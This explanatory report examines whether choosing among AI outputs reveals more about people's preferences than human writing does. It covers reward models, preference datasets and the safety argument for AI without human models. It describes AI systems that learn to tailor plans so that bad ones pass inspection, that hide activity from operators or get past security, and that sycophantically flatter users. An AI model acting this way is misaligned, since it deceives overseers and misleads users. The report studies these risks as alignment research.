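# Does choosing among AI outputs reveal more about people than human-written text already does?

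## What is being compared, and why would anyone want to know?

AI systems such as language models and image generators learn mostly from things people have made, including books, web pages, computer code, photographs and technical drawings. A human-written corpus is a collection of such work that developers use to train AI. Until a few years ago, nearly all public training data was made by people. Now people ask AI systems for text, pictures and designs, publish the outputs they choose to keep and discard the rest. When developers next gather public data, they collect the published outputs along with everything else.

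A proposal is an output that an AI system offers and a person may keep or discard. Adoption means keeping a proposal and using it, for example by publishing it. An adoption gives an observer some evidence about the person, who could have taken a different proposal or none. Writing also gives evidence about its author, who settles on a subject, throws out drafts and prefers one wording to another. A human-written corpus is therefore already an enormous record of human choices, and whether choosing among AI proposals adds much to that record is an open question.

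### An engineer and a bridge

Suppose an engineer has to put a footbridge over a river. The engineer might design it alone and publish the drawings, or might pick one of eight designs proposed by an AI system and publish that. Some years later, a developer trains a problem-solving AI system on a large collection of published designs that includes this bridge. A system like this, trained after adopted outputs have entered the data, is called a later solver. What could it learn about the engineer's wishes, and does that depend on whether the engineer drew the design or chose it?

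Suppose the engineer would love a thin deck that twists as it crosses the water, but lacks the mathematics to make one stand up. Working alone, the engineer publishes a plain beam, and a later solver could easily conclude that the engineer wanted a plain beam. The engineer's preference is hidden by a lack of production ability, which is how well a person can make the thing they want. If the AI system proposes a twisting deck among other designs, the engineer only has to recognise it. That takes judging ability, which is how well a person can tell which of several finished things serves their goals. Many people can judge things they can't make, as when someone who can't cook recognises a good dinner.

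Research on how machines might learn goals from behaviour relies on the distinction between judging behaviour and performing it. The model of choice in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) assumes that people can recognise better and worse behaviour when they see it, while many methods that learn by imitation assume that people can perform well themselves, with some noise. People recognise good behaviour less reliably when they have little expertise.

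A person's pick also depends on their choice set, which is the options they pick from, whether shown or only implied. If all eight proposals are arches, the engineer's choice of an arch is no evidence of whether they prefer arches to beams. The engineer who works alone has an implied choice set of every bridge they could have thought of and drawn.

The rest of the set can even change which option people choose. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, asked fifty people to pick their favourite poster from grids of eight. People chose one of the two middle designs 56% of the time when the posters in a grid ranged widely in style, but 34% of the time when the posters were all much alike. The researchers made the posters by hand to imitate what an image generator offers. The grids of similar posters also held extra designs from the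 middle of the range, which the count seems to leave out, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, the preference for middle designs varied with the other posters in the grid, so a later solver could go wrong by reading it as fixed.

The engineer's pick has a close real counterpart in drone design. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) gave 156 students, most from an engineering design course and the rest drone hobbyists, sets of two, eight or sixteen AI-generated drones. The students picked the drone they thought would best do a job such as watching a wildfire, and the researchers scored their picks against simulated performance. Students did best when they saw only the performance figures, and worse when they saw pictures. On the two-option problem, 155 students picked the odd-looking, better-performing drone from the figures alone, and 55 of those switched to the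 conventional-looking one when they also saw a picture.

Xu and colleagues allow that the 55 may have been misled by a familiar shape, or may have noticed something the simulator left out, such as how hard a lopsided drone would be to repair. A later solver that found the conventional drone in its training data could not tell which, because the same published design could result from a goal, a belief about drones or the layout of a screen.

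There is still little evidence that the bridge designs people choose end up in AI training data. *BridgeNet* (Bleker, Güneş and D'Acunto, 2025) provides 20,000 bridge structures for training AI, all generated by a computer program. Engineering firms are reluctant to give away their portfolios. But Bleker and colleagues plan to add real bridges, and people already publish large amounts of AI-generated text, pictures and code that they have chosen to use.

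### Why keep an AI ignorant of people?

The question matters because some AI safety researchers want systems that are superb at physics or engineering but have almost no human model. A human model is whatever an AI system has learned that lets it predict what people want, believe or approve of. One plan, called STEM AI, would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics.

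In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for caution about human models. Kumar worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They first distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving a plan after a limited look at it. They use "human models" to mean models of these procedures.

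Their main example is a mass transit system for a new city. The operators have an artificial general intelligence, a system whose abilities span the range of human thinking, but they aren't quite sure it is safe. They run it in isolation on data from made-up cities, some of them outlandish. It produces sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and metrics. The operators must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

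Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends heavily on whether the system has a human model. Without one, the system can make a plan look good mainly by knowing about transport, so a good-looking plan is decent evidence of a good plan. A system that has learned what people approve of can also make a plan look good by tailoring it to the inspectors.

In an invented example, a system that knows nothing about people might produce, out of every hundred plans, ten that are good and look good, and two that are bad but happen to look good. Ten of the twelve plans that pass inspection would then be good, or 83%. If the system knew what inspectors like, twelve bad plans might pass instead of two. Only ten of the twenty-two plans that pass would then be good, or 45%, even though the inspectors are no worse at their job. How far the figure falls in practice depends on how much easier it is to write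 a persuasive bad plan than a good one, which Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate.

They express this using mutual information, which measures how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The more mutual information there is between a system's outputs and the judgement of the people who check them, the less independent the check is. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that as the score rises, it has less to do with knowing the subject.

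The check can fail even if the system knows nothing about people. If the developers reject a strange-looking plan, debug the system and try again, over many rounds they will drift towards versions that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its inspectors directly. In the bridge story, a similar loop runs through the public record. Engineers keep the designs that look right to them, and the next solver learns from those designs.

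A separate argument is that if developers introduce an ordinary bug, how the system misbehaves will depend on what it has learned. Suppose a mistake reverses the sign of the system's objective, so that it pursues the opposite of what its developers intended. That is far worse if the objective refers to human preferences than if it refers to solving puzzles. OpenAI had a small accident like this in 2019, while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, and also flipped a second term in a way that kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else while the researchers slept, and they found out only when training had finished. Without the ratings, the bug would not have pushed the model towards such text.

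The other danger is manipulation. A system that can predict which mistakes people make can more easily hide its activity from its operators, get past their security or talk them into something. Kumar and Garrabrant think an accurate model of people needs only a small design change to become a system that uses the model against them.

They also concede that it is hard to say what a useful task is without referring to what people want, and that a system that models people may perform better. Most important for the bridge, they accept that even abstract tasks reveal a little about the people who set them. A transit system is for people to ride, and a set of puzzles carries traces of whoever designed it. The same is true of the computer-generated bridges of Bleker and colleagues, who threw out any candidate that was too tall or too wide for its span, or whose deck turned by more than 15 degrees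 from one member to the next. No engineer chose any single bridge in that collection, but the filter reflects somebody's idea of a reasonable one. If adopted designs reveal more about people than designs that people drew unaided, a developer who removes all the novels and chat logs from the training data and keeps "only the engineering" may remove less information about people than it seems.

Others have considered limiting what AI learns about people for a related reason. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, starts from the worry that it may be easier for a system to learn to predict what a human would say than to answer questions honestly. Hiding some facts about humans, or about the training process, might push it back towards honesty. By contrast, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in TIME's *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*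 (2025), describes a "Scientist AI" whose model of the world might well include human psychology. It is meant to be safe because its makers would not build it to imitate or please anyone.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed the proposal with Garrabrant in 2021. By then Garrabrant's reasons had shifted. His main reason was now that overseers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw little hope of telling whether a system that models people does so for legitimate ends or to manipulate them.

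Shah accepted that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but he thought that avoiding human models would mean giving up much of the human oversight that could make a system safe. In one of the more promising approaches to safety, humans oversee a system's reasoning and give it feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. A system overseen this way will tend to learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them. Shah thought this oversight could do a great deal for safety, and he doubted that a system without human models would be much use.

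The two agreed that how much a system models humans depends mainly on its task. Shah suggested thinking of human modelling as a scale. For a physics task, he guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in the system by ten, though he admitted he made the number up. For sales or marketing, it might add 1%, because the task already involves a lot of information about people. Structural engineering, including bridge design, belongs near the physics end, where there is so little human information to begin with that even a modest addition from feedback could be a large share of the total.

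### Two views of the same pick

Nobody seems to have published an argument about whether adopting AI outputs reveals more about people than writing does. Some research addresses related problems. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), for example, examines how well several AI systems match users' tastes when they retrain on one another's outputs after users have curated them to those tastes. It does not compare choosing an output with writing a text. This report therefore assembles both positions from such related work, and the researchers behind it should not be assumed to hold either one.

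One argument that adoption adds little is that people selected the training text as well as writing it. Authors cut passages, editors rejected submissions, and readers shared some texts and ignored others. Writing is also less limited by what people can make than the beam example suggests. An engineer who can't design a twisting deck can still write that they would like one, and reviews, complaints and objections to planning applications are full of wishes for things the writers don't know how to make. Ordinary posts contain enough of these wishes that *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* presents a method for turning them into preference data.

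A pick seems to carry little information by comparison. One choice from eight gives at most three bits, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers, and the eight proposals came from a system that had already learned from human designs. A pick also leaves out the engineer's reasons, which a written paragraph about the bridge can include. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) makes the general point that a few observed actions often fit several different sets of preferences, because people act on false beliefs and biases.

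The opposing argument is that everything people make reflects both what they want and what they can manage, and more human work doesn't separate the two. Choosing among a machine's proposals partly separates them, because an engineer no longer needs the skill to build a twisting deck, and whether to accept one depends on goals and judgement. The machine can also propose bridges that no engineer would have drawn, so the older record can't contain people's reactions to them. Adopting a proposal also carries more responsibility than stating a preference, since an engineer who publishes a daring design has to defend it, while anyone can write that they admire daring bridges.

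People can also express a lot by picking among AI outputs. Gwern, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, describes people who make pictures with AI as editors or curators, and tries to count the information each step adds to an illustration. For one picture, the upper limit is the same for the repeated picking as for the typed prompt. Someone who thinks picks reveal a great deal can cite the figure for picking, and someone who thinks writing already reveals enough can cite the figure for the prompt.

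Much depends on when the engineer came to want the twisting deck. If similar engineers have been writing about such decks for years, a later solver could have learned of the wish from their text, without any AI system proposing a design. But earlier writing would not have contained the wish if the engineer formed it only on seeing the design on the screen.

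## What does human-written text already reveal about what people want?

People already write about what they want, and authors, editors and readers already make choices about what gets written, published and read. Developers also choose which texts go into a training set, often guided by readers' votes. Someone could therefore argue that the AI outputs people adopt add little to what this text reveals.

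### Votes that decided what went into training data

OpenAI used Reddit users' choices to build WebText, the training data for GPT-2. According to a footnote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it collected 8 million web pages, all from Reddit links that other users' votes had given a score of at least 3. OpenAI took the score as a rough sign that people had found a page interesting, whether because it was educational or funny. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the pages without their scores, so the model could learn what sort of page Reddit users liked to share, but the training data left out the pages they had ignored.

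Developers still use votes to filter text, though less directly. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), a comparison of ways to build training sets, researchers trained a small program to recognise good web pages by showing it about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random pages. Some of the good examples were posts that Reddit users had voted up on Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers kept the tenth of the web pages that most resembled the good examples, which came to trillions of words. A model trained on pages chosen this way scored 41.0 on a group of standard tests, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia.

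The other good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes is a synthetic dataset. The filter therefore also favoured pages that resembled AI-written answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an openly documented language model, describes much the same recipe, with two collections of chatbot conversations added to the good examples. So even when a recent corpus is mostly human writing, AI outputs may have partly determined which pages were included.

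About one in eighty of the web documents that the Olmo developers started with made it into their final training mix. Most of the others were spam, too short, in other languages or copies of something else. The developers knew that removing copies had a drawback, because the number of copies of a page is a weak sign of its quality. Each person who reposts a page has chosen it, but after the clean-up a page that many people reposted looks much like one that nobody did.

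### Votes that kept both options

A filter keeps only the text people preferred, but some older records also include the text they liked less. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes training models on votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and on Wikipedia changes that an editor later undid. The restored page counted as better than the changed one, so each reversal recorded a choice between two visible texts.

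The Stanford Human Preferences dataset is a larger record of this kind. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues collected 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments in which both comments answer the same question. People wrote the comments, and other people voted on them. The questions come from 18 forums on subjects from baking to law, and a forum for engineers supplied the most pairs, nearly 63,000.

A higher score doesn't prove that people liked a comment more, because early comments have longer to collect votes. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore counted one comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and still scored higher. For example, if one reply goes up at nine o'clock and gets 20 points, and another goes up at noon and gets 35, the noon reply is preferred. If the scores were reversed, the researchers would leave the pair out.

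A language model trained on these pairs can pick the preferred comment in about 72% of new pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The experiments in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still use votes from four of the forums, including the one for engineers.

Forum votes can already show a preference for something the voter couldn't have written, which is supposed to be what makes choosing among AI outputs special. Someone who couldn't explain how to stop a footbridge from swaying can still vote for the best explanation. But somebody has to have written that explanation, so if no engineer on the forum can design a twisting deck that stands up, nobody can vote for one.

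The votes have other weaknesses as evidence of what people want. Reddit shows users the current score, and a high score attracts further votes, so the totals partly reflect people following one another. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from Western countries. Ethayarajh and colleagues contrasted their dataset with one from the AI company Anthropic, in which people compare machine-written replies, and thought the two kinds of text were different enough to complement each other.

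If votes on human writing tell us most of what choices among AI outputs would, a model trained on the votes should be able to predict the choices. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *WorldPM*. They trained a reward model, an AI model that predicts which outputs people prefer, on 800,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. They then tested it on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The model predicted 62.8% of the visitors' choices, compared with 60.2% for an existing reward model built for judging chatbots. When they used only votes on answers about mathematics, the result was 62.9%.

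That is good evidence that adoption adds little. People who vote for a clear proof seem to like some of the same things as people choosing between chatbots. But 62.8% is not very far above the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues went on to train models on 15 million pairs. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting answers with deliberate flaws, and the largest also got better at recognising correct answers, but more votes did not improve their predictions of subjective preferences. The researchers suspect that some judges like long, elaborate answers, while the models were learning to give length less weight. People's subjective choices may also be too inconsistent for any model to predict much better.

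Votes on human writing can stand in for some of the newer data. Wang and colleagues trained the forum-trained model further on other preference datasets. For a medium-sized model, training on the forum votes first raised the score on the Chatbot Arena test by 1.6 percentage points when the further data held about 7,000 comparisons, but by only 0.6 points when it held 800,000. The smaller gain is consistent with a good deal of overlap between the two sources, although extra data of almost any kind tends to help less when there is already plenty.

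### What a model can work out without labelled choices

Writing also reveals things about its authors that they didn't mean to disclose. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, from a collection published in 2006. With their method, a language model identified the man's post about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the five people they recruited for the same task. The posts predate today's chatbots, so the clues must have come from the human writing.

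Models can also be badly wrong about authors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treats it as well established that language models can infer authors' attributes from text, but it reports that six leading models misjudged authors' ages. It used only three texts, chosen to run against stereotype, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Even a correct guess about an author's age or sex reveals little about what that author wants. For example, knowing that an engineer is a sixty-year-old woman doesn't tell us whether she would like a twisting deck.

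Wen and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to the question of adoption. It tested whether a language model could judge helpfulness without examples of people's judgements. They used versions of Meta's Llama models that had been through only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

The method gives the model many questions, each with two answers and a claim that one answer is more helpful and harmless than the other. The model labels each claim true or false. It usually starts with eight random labels, then labels one claim at a time using all the other labels as context. A search procedure keeps revising the labels so that each is easy to predict from the rest, and it rules out contradictions, such as A being better than B and B being better than A. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

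On one standard set of answers from AI assistants, the resulting model agreed with the majority of four human judges 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on human labels. So pretraining alone let the model predict people's choices among AI outputs slightly better than training on examples of those choices did. The comparison slightly favors the method, because each human label in the training data came from one person, while the test used the majority of four. Both models were also still judged by how well they matched people's choices.

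The researchers also tried the method on a commercial system. They trained one assistant, based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, with a reward model trained on 5,000 self-labelled comparisons, and another with a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. The two assistants did about equally well on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, and it had presumably learned from human choices itself.

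This complication affects much of the research on AI feedback, in which an AI system's judgements replace people's. Wen and colleagues also trained Llama on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already learned from human feedback, and got 65.2%, almost the same as with human labels. They suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may have limited how well it could judge. An experiment that replaces human labels with GPT-4o's still depends on human choices, but they were made at an earlier stage and are harder to see. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown.

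The pretrained Llama models are a cleaner but still imperfect test. Meta has not released their training data, so Wen and colleagues couldn't check what was in it. By the time Meta trained these models, the web held AI outputs that people had chosen to publish, and the models may have learned some of what makes an answer helpful from those outputs.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that their method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one mentions the sun, and asked the model which poem was better. The model did no better than chance, because it had learned what people in general say about good poems, which doesn't reveal one person's fondness for the sun.

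People have written a great deal about wanting safe or affordable bridges, just as they have about wanting helpful answers. A liking for twisting decks might be more like the liking for sun poems. Other people's writing would not reveal it, so the engineer would have to show it, which could take a few choices or a single sentence.

### Extracting preferences from ordinary writing

*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* describes a way to create preference data from what individual people have written. Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues assume that someone who posts a review or an explanation has an idea of what a good answer looks like. A language model reads each post, writes a question that the post might answer, and checks whether it does. If it doesn't, the researchers drop the question. The model being trained then writes several answers to each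 remaining question, and a judge model scores them using the original post as a reference. The best and worst answers become a preference pair for training.

Tan and colleagues applied this to 60,000 texts, mostly from the web. Their model won 35.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, after an adjustment for length. A similar model trained on a standard set of questions, without posts for the judge to refer to, won 26.6%. With a less polished starting model, the gain was only 2 points. In a separate test, training on book reviews from Goodreads worked better than training on general web text. It also worked better than training on questions drawn from the same reviews with the reviews hidden from the judge, so the reviews themselves seem to have helped.

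It is less clear that the posts helped by revealing preferences, because they also supply facts, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. A judge that can see a well-informed post will give higher marks to answers that get the facts right. For example, if the post explains why a footbridge swayed when crowds walked across it, an answer that agrees with the post will tend to be correct, whatever its author happens to like.

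GPT-4 Turbo judged the comparisons, and a version of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions rated the quality of the original texts. Both models had also been trained on people's choices among AI outputs, so the result is weak evidence about how much a model could learn from human writing if nobody had ever chosen among AI outputs.

### Love and freedom

If human writing contained one clear account of what people value, models trained on enough of it should roughly agree. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten of the best openly available reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or piece of a word, and each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 of them, depending on its vocabulary.

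Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on people's preferences. Four of the ten reward models started from Gemma, a family of models from Google, and six from Llama. One developer made reward models from both families using the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

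Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined the difference more systematically. They used 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people. The researchers gave the same ten models 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower.

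The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. This is a useful check because a model with a general tendency to score certain words highly would do so for both kinds of question. The researchers also tested words for moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. The differences between the families did not reverse for these words, so a general tendency is harder to rule out.

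The families differ less than "Love" and "Freedom" suggest. Both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. The overall difference between the families was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

Christian and colleagues then compared how likely a Gemma model and a Llama model were to produce each word before they were turned into reward models, and found the same split. It appeared even in versions that had only been pretrained. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, Llama was always relatively more likely to produce "Freedom" and Gemma "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

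To see how long the difference would last, the researchers trained reward models from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. The researchers then used a second dataset to train models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. Gemma and Llama needed roughly 100,000 pairs to become close. In an exploratory test, Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

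A pair of reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences still showed a striking gap. These developers had used a different training method, which deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too. Christian and colleagues didn't run the experiment that would separate the effect of the method from that of the data, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 preferences can never be enough.

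The study gives some support to the view that adopted outputs add little to what human-written text already reveals. Pretraining strongly shapes what a model later rewards, and training on tens of thousands of explicit choices doesn't erase that influence. But the influence can last without accurately reflecting what people value. Gemma and Llama were both pretrained largely on human writing and ended up with different leanings, so at least one of them is an imperfect guide to people's values.

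It isn't clear why Google's and Meta's models differ. The companies may have collected different pages or filtered them differently, in which case those choices affected the models' apparent values. Or they may have used similar text but trained their models on it differently. Christian and colleagues compared finished models, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart. Either way, what a developer learns about people from human writing depends partly on who assembled the text and how they trained the model.

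Training on people's explicit choices did bring the two models closer, but this doesn't by itself show that choosing reveals something writing leaves unclear. Training two models on the same labels tends to make them agree even if the labels are poor. If someone had labelled all 106,000 pairs in favour of whichever answer mentioned the sun, both models would probably have come to favour such answers.

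Another reason to be careful about inferring values from text is that how often people write about something depends on much besides how much they want it. Engineers, for example, rarely write that they want a bridge to stay up. Yet Christian and colleagues (2025) found that reward models tend to overvalue common words.

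## Does choosing separate what people want from what they can do?

The things people make can mislead an observer about what they want as easily as the topics they write about can. An engineer who designs a plain beam may have wanted something cheap or may have been unable to design anything better. Ten more plain beams wouldn't show which, because we would expect them in either case.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes the person's skill, knowledge, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions.

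Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if the observer can choose the planner to go with it, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. For example, the engineer might want decks to twist and still draw beams.

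Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and by that measure some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the engineer wants nothing and just acts this way. Another is that the engineer wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, and a third is that they hate those actions and always do what they hate most. A programmer could write any of these by adding a few lines to a description of the behaviour. A realistic account would be longer because it would have to specify which biases affect which decisions, and by how much.

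Favouring the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. If "the engineer likes cheap bridges and tries to get what they like" fits the behaviour, so does "the engineer dislikes cheap bridges and tries to get what they dislike", and the second program is hardly longer than the first. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short. The claim that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones is a plausible conjecture.

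All of this applies to choosing as well as making. An engineer who picks a twisting deck from eight proposals might love it, or might hate it and always pick designs they hate. To learn anything about goals, an observer has to assume something about how people act, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation alone can't supply that assumption. People evidently share some such assumptions, because they often agree about what somebody else wants.

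Choosing could still help if it required a more believable assumption. "People usually pick the option they like best from those in front of them" is easier to believe than "people usually manage to make the thing they would like best".

### Wanted it cheap, or could do no better

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out a formula for this sort of assumption. They treat many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, in which people are more likely to choose the options they value more:

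P(c) ∝ exp(β·r(c))

Here P(c) is the chance that the person chooses option c, and r(c) is the number their reward function gives it. The function exp raises 2.718 to the power in brackets. Dividing each result by the total for the whole choice set turns the results into chances. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. At zero they pick at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the option they value most.

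Suppose an engineer wants either a cheap bridge or a striking one, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. There are three possible bridges, and β is 1.

| Bridge | Value if the engineer wants cheap | Chance of choosing it | Value if the engineer wants striking | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam | 2 | 67% | 0 | 9% |
| Arch | 1 | 24% | 1 | 24% |
| Twisting deck | 0 | 9% | 2 | 67% |

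The engineer, working alone, publishes the beam. If the observer believes the engineer could have designed any of the three, seeing the beam should raise their estimate that the engineer wanted a cheap bridge from 50% to 88%. If the observer believes the engineer could design only beams, the estimate should stay at 50%, because the engineer would have published a beam whatever they wanted. An observer who thinks both cases are equally likely should end up at about 60%. What the observer can infer from the same design therefore depends on what else they think the engineer could have designed.

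Now suppose an AI system shows the engineer all three bridges, and the engineer picks the twisting deck. The chance that they wanted something striking is 88%, and the observer doesn't need to know whether the engineer can draw. If the engineer picks the beam instead, the observer has good reason to think they wanted it. This is the best argument that choosing separates wants from abilities.

Jeon and colleagues call a choice set explicit if people are shown the options, as with the eight proposals, and implicit if they aren't, as in writing and drawing. An implicit set can include far more options than anyone could display, but an observer can easily misjudge which options it includes.

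Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The joystick is so awkward that the person's best attempt spills most of the cup. If the robot's software assumes the person could have made any movement, it will infer that they wanted to spill the coffee. If it assumes they could have done nothing else, it will learn nothing about what they wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey prefer the second mistake, because the first can leave the robot certain of the wrong goal.

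They solved this by comparing each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as a version with fewer joystick commands. Ten students then tried to teach a robot three tasks that they couldn't demonstrate properly. The new method recovered the intended goals more accurately than one that assumed the students could do anything. So an observer can partly separate wants from abilities without offering anyone a choice. But the observer needs some idea of what a clumsier attempt would look like, which is easier to work out for an arm carrying a cup than for a bridge.

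Waiting for more demonstrations is a slow way to learn what someone can do, because people mostly show their best attempts. In one calculation, a fairly reliable person can either tilt a cup or turn it over. Even after 50 demonstrations, a robot watching has at most a 29% chance of having seen the cup turned over. Similarly, engineers don't publish the designs they like least, so their portfolios reveal little about the range of bridges they could have designed.

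Explicit sets have a weakness too. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, the robot can learn what they think of crossing the rug, but not whether they care about reaching the goal. A demonstration can reveal both, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

The engineer also has options besides adopting one of the eight proposals as it is. They could ask for eight more, alter one, or reject them all and draw their own. An engineer who draws well has a better fallback, so they may reject a set from which a weaker engineer would keep the least bad design. How well people can design therefore still affects whether they adopt anything, even if it has little effect on which of the eight they like best.

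### Careless picks and honest mistakes

Choosing still takes judgement, attention and effort, which are all part of β in the formula. If the engineer glances at the three bridges and picks almost at random, with a β of 0.1, choosing the twisting deck raises the chance that they wanted something striking to only 55%.

An observer who overestimates β can be badly wrong about what someone wants. Suppose the engineer wants a striking bridge but picks the beam by mistake. An observer who assumes a β of 1 will put the odds that the engineer wanted a cheap bridge at about 7 to 1, but assuming a β of 3 raises those odds to about 400 to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that this error grows exponentially with the assumed β, so they recommend guessing low. They also recommend measuring β separately for each kind of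 behaviour, because people may be much better at comparing things than at demonstrating them.

But β describes random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many choices, unlike mistakes that most people make in the same direction. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were too optimistic about how their actions would turn out, measuring β did not improve what the software learned about their goals.

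Two groups of experiments suggest that people who judge AI outputs share mistakes of this kind. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked some crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of AI-written texts and others to mark particular errors in them. A refusal to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the texts themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in the assertive texts. They also thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

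Assertive texts also got higher ratings for quality. This could be because confidence impresses people, or because good answers tend to sound confident. Either way, an engineer comparing eight bridges could be swayed by how confidently the AI system describes each one.

The second group concerns sycophancy, in which an AI system wins approval by agreeing with people or flattering them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 choices between pairs of AI answers. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it, although no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

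Sharma and colleagues then showed crowdworkers pairs of answers addressed to someone who held one of 266 misconceptions. One answer corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other agreed with it persuasively. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so they most likely misjudged what was true rather than enjoyed being agreed with. The researchers had made the test hard by selecting each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts.

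Later research makes the preference for agreement look weaker and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is not a fault if the user is right. They used an AI model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for visitors to Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people in five countries to study differences in values. The gaps were often largest when the user was right.

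For unsound claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A later solver could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people like flattery, depending on who chose and what instructions they had.

Some of the apparent preference for flattery may come from AI judges rather than people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), human judges preferred sycophantic answers about half the time, while AI judges preferred them roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human judges with AI ones could easily add a preference that people don't have.

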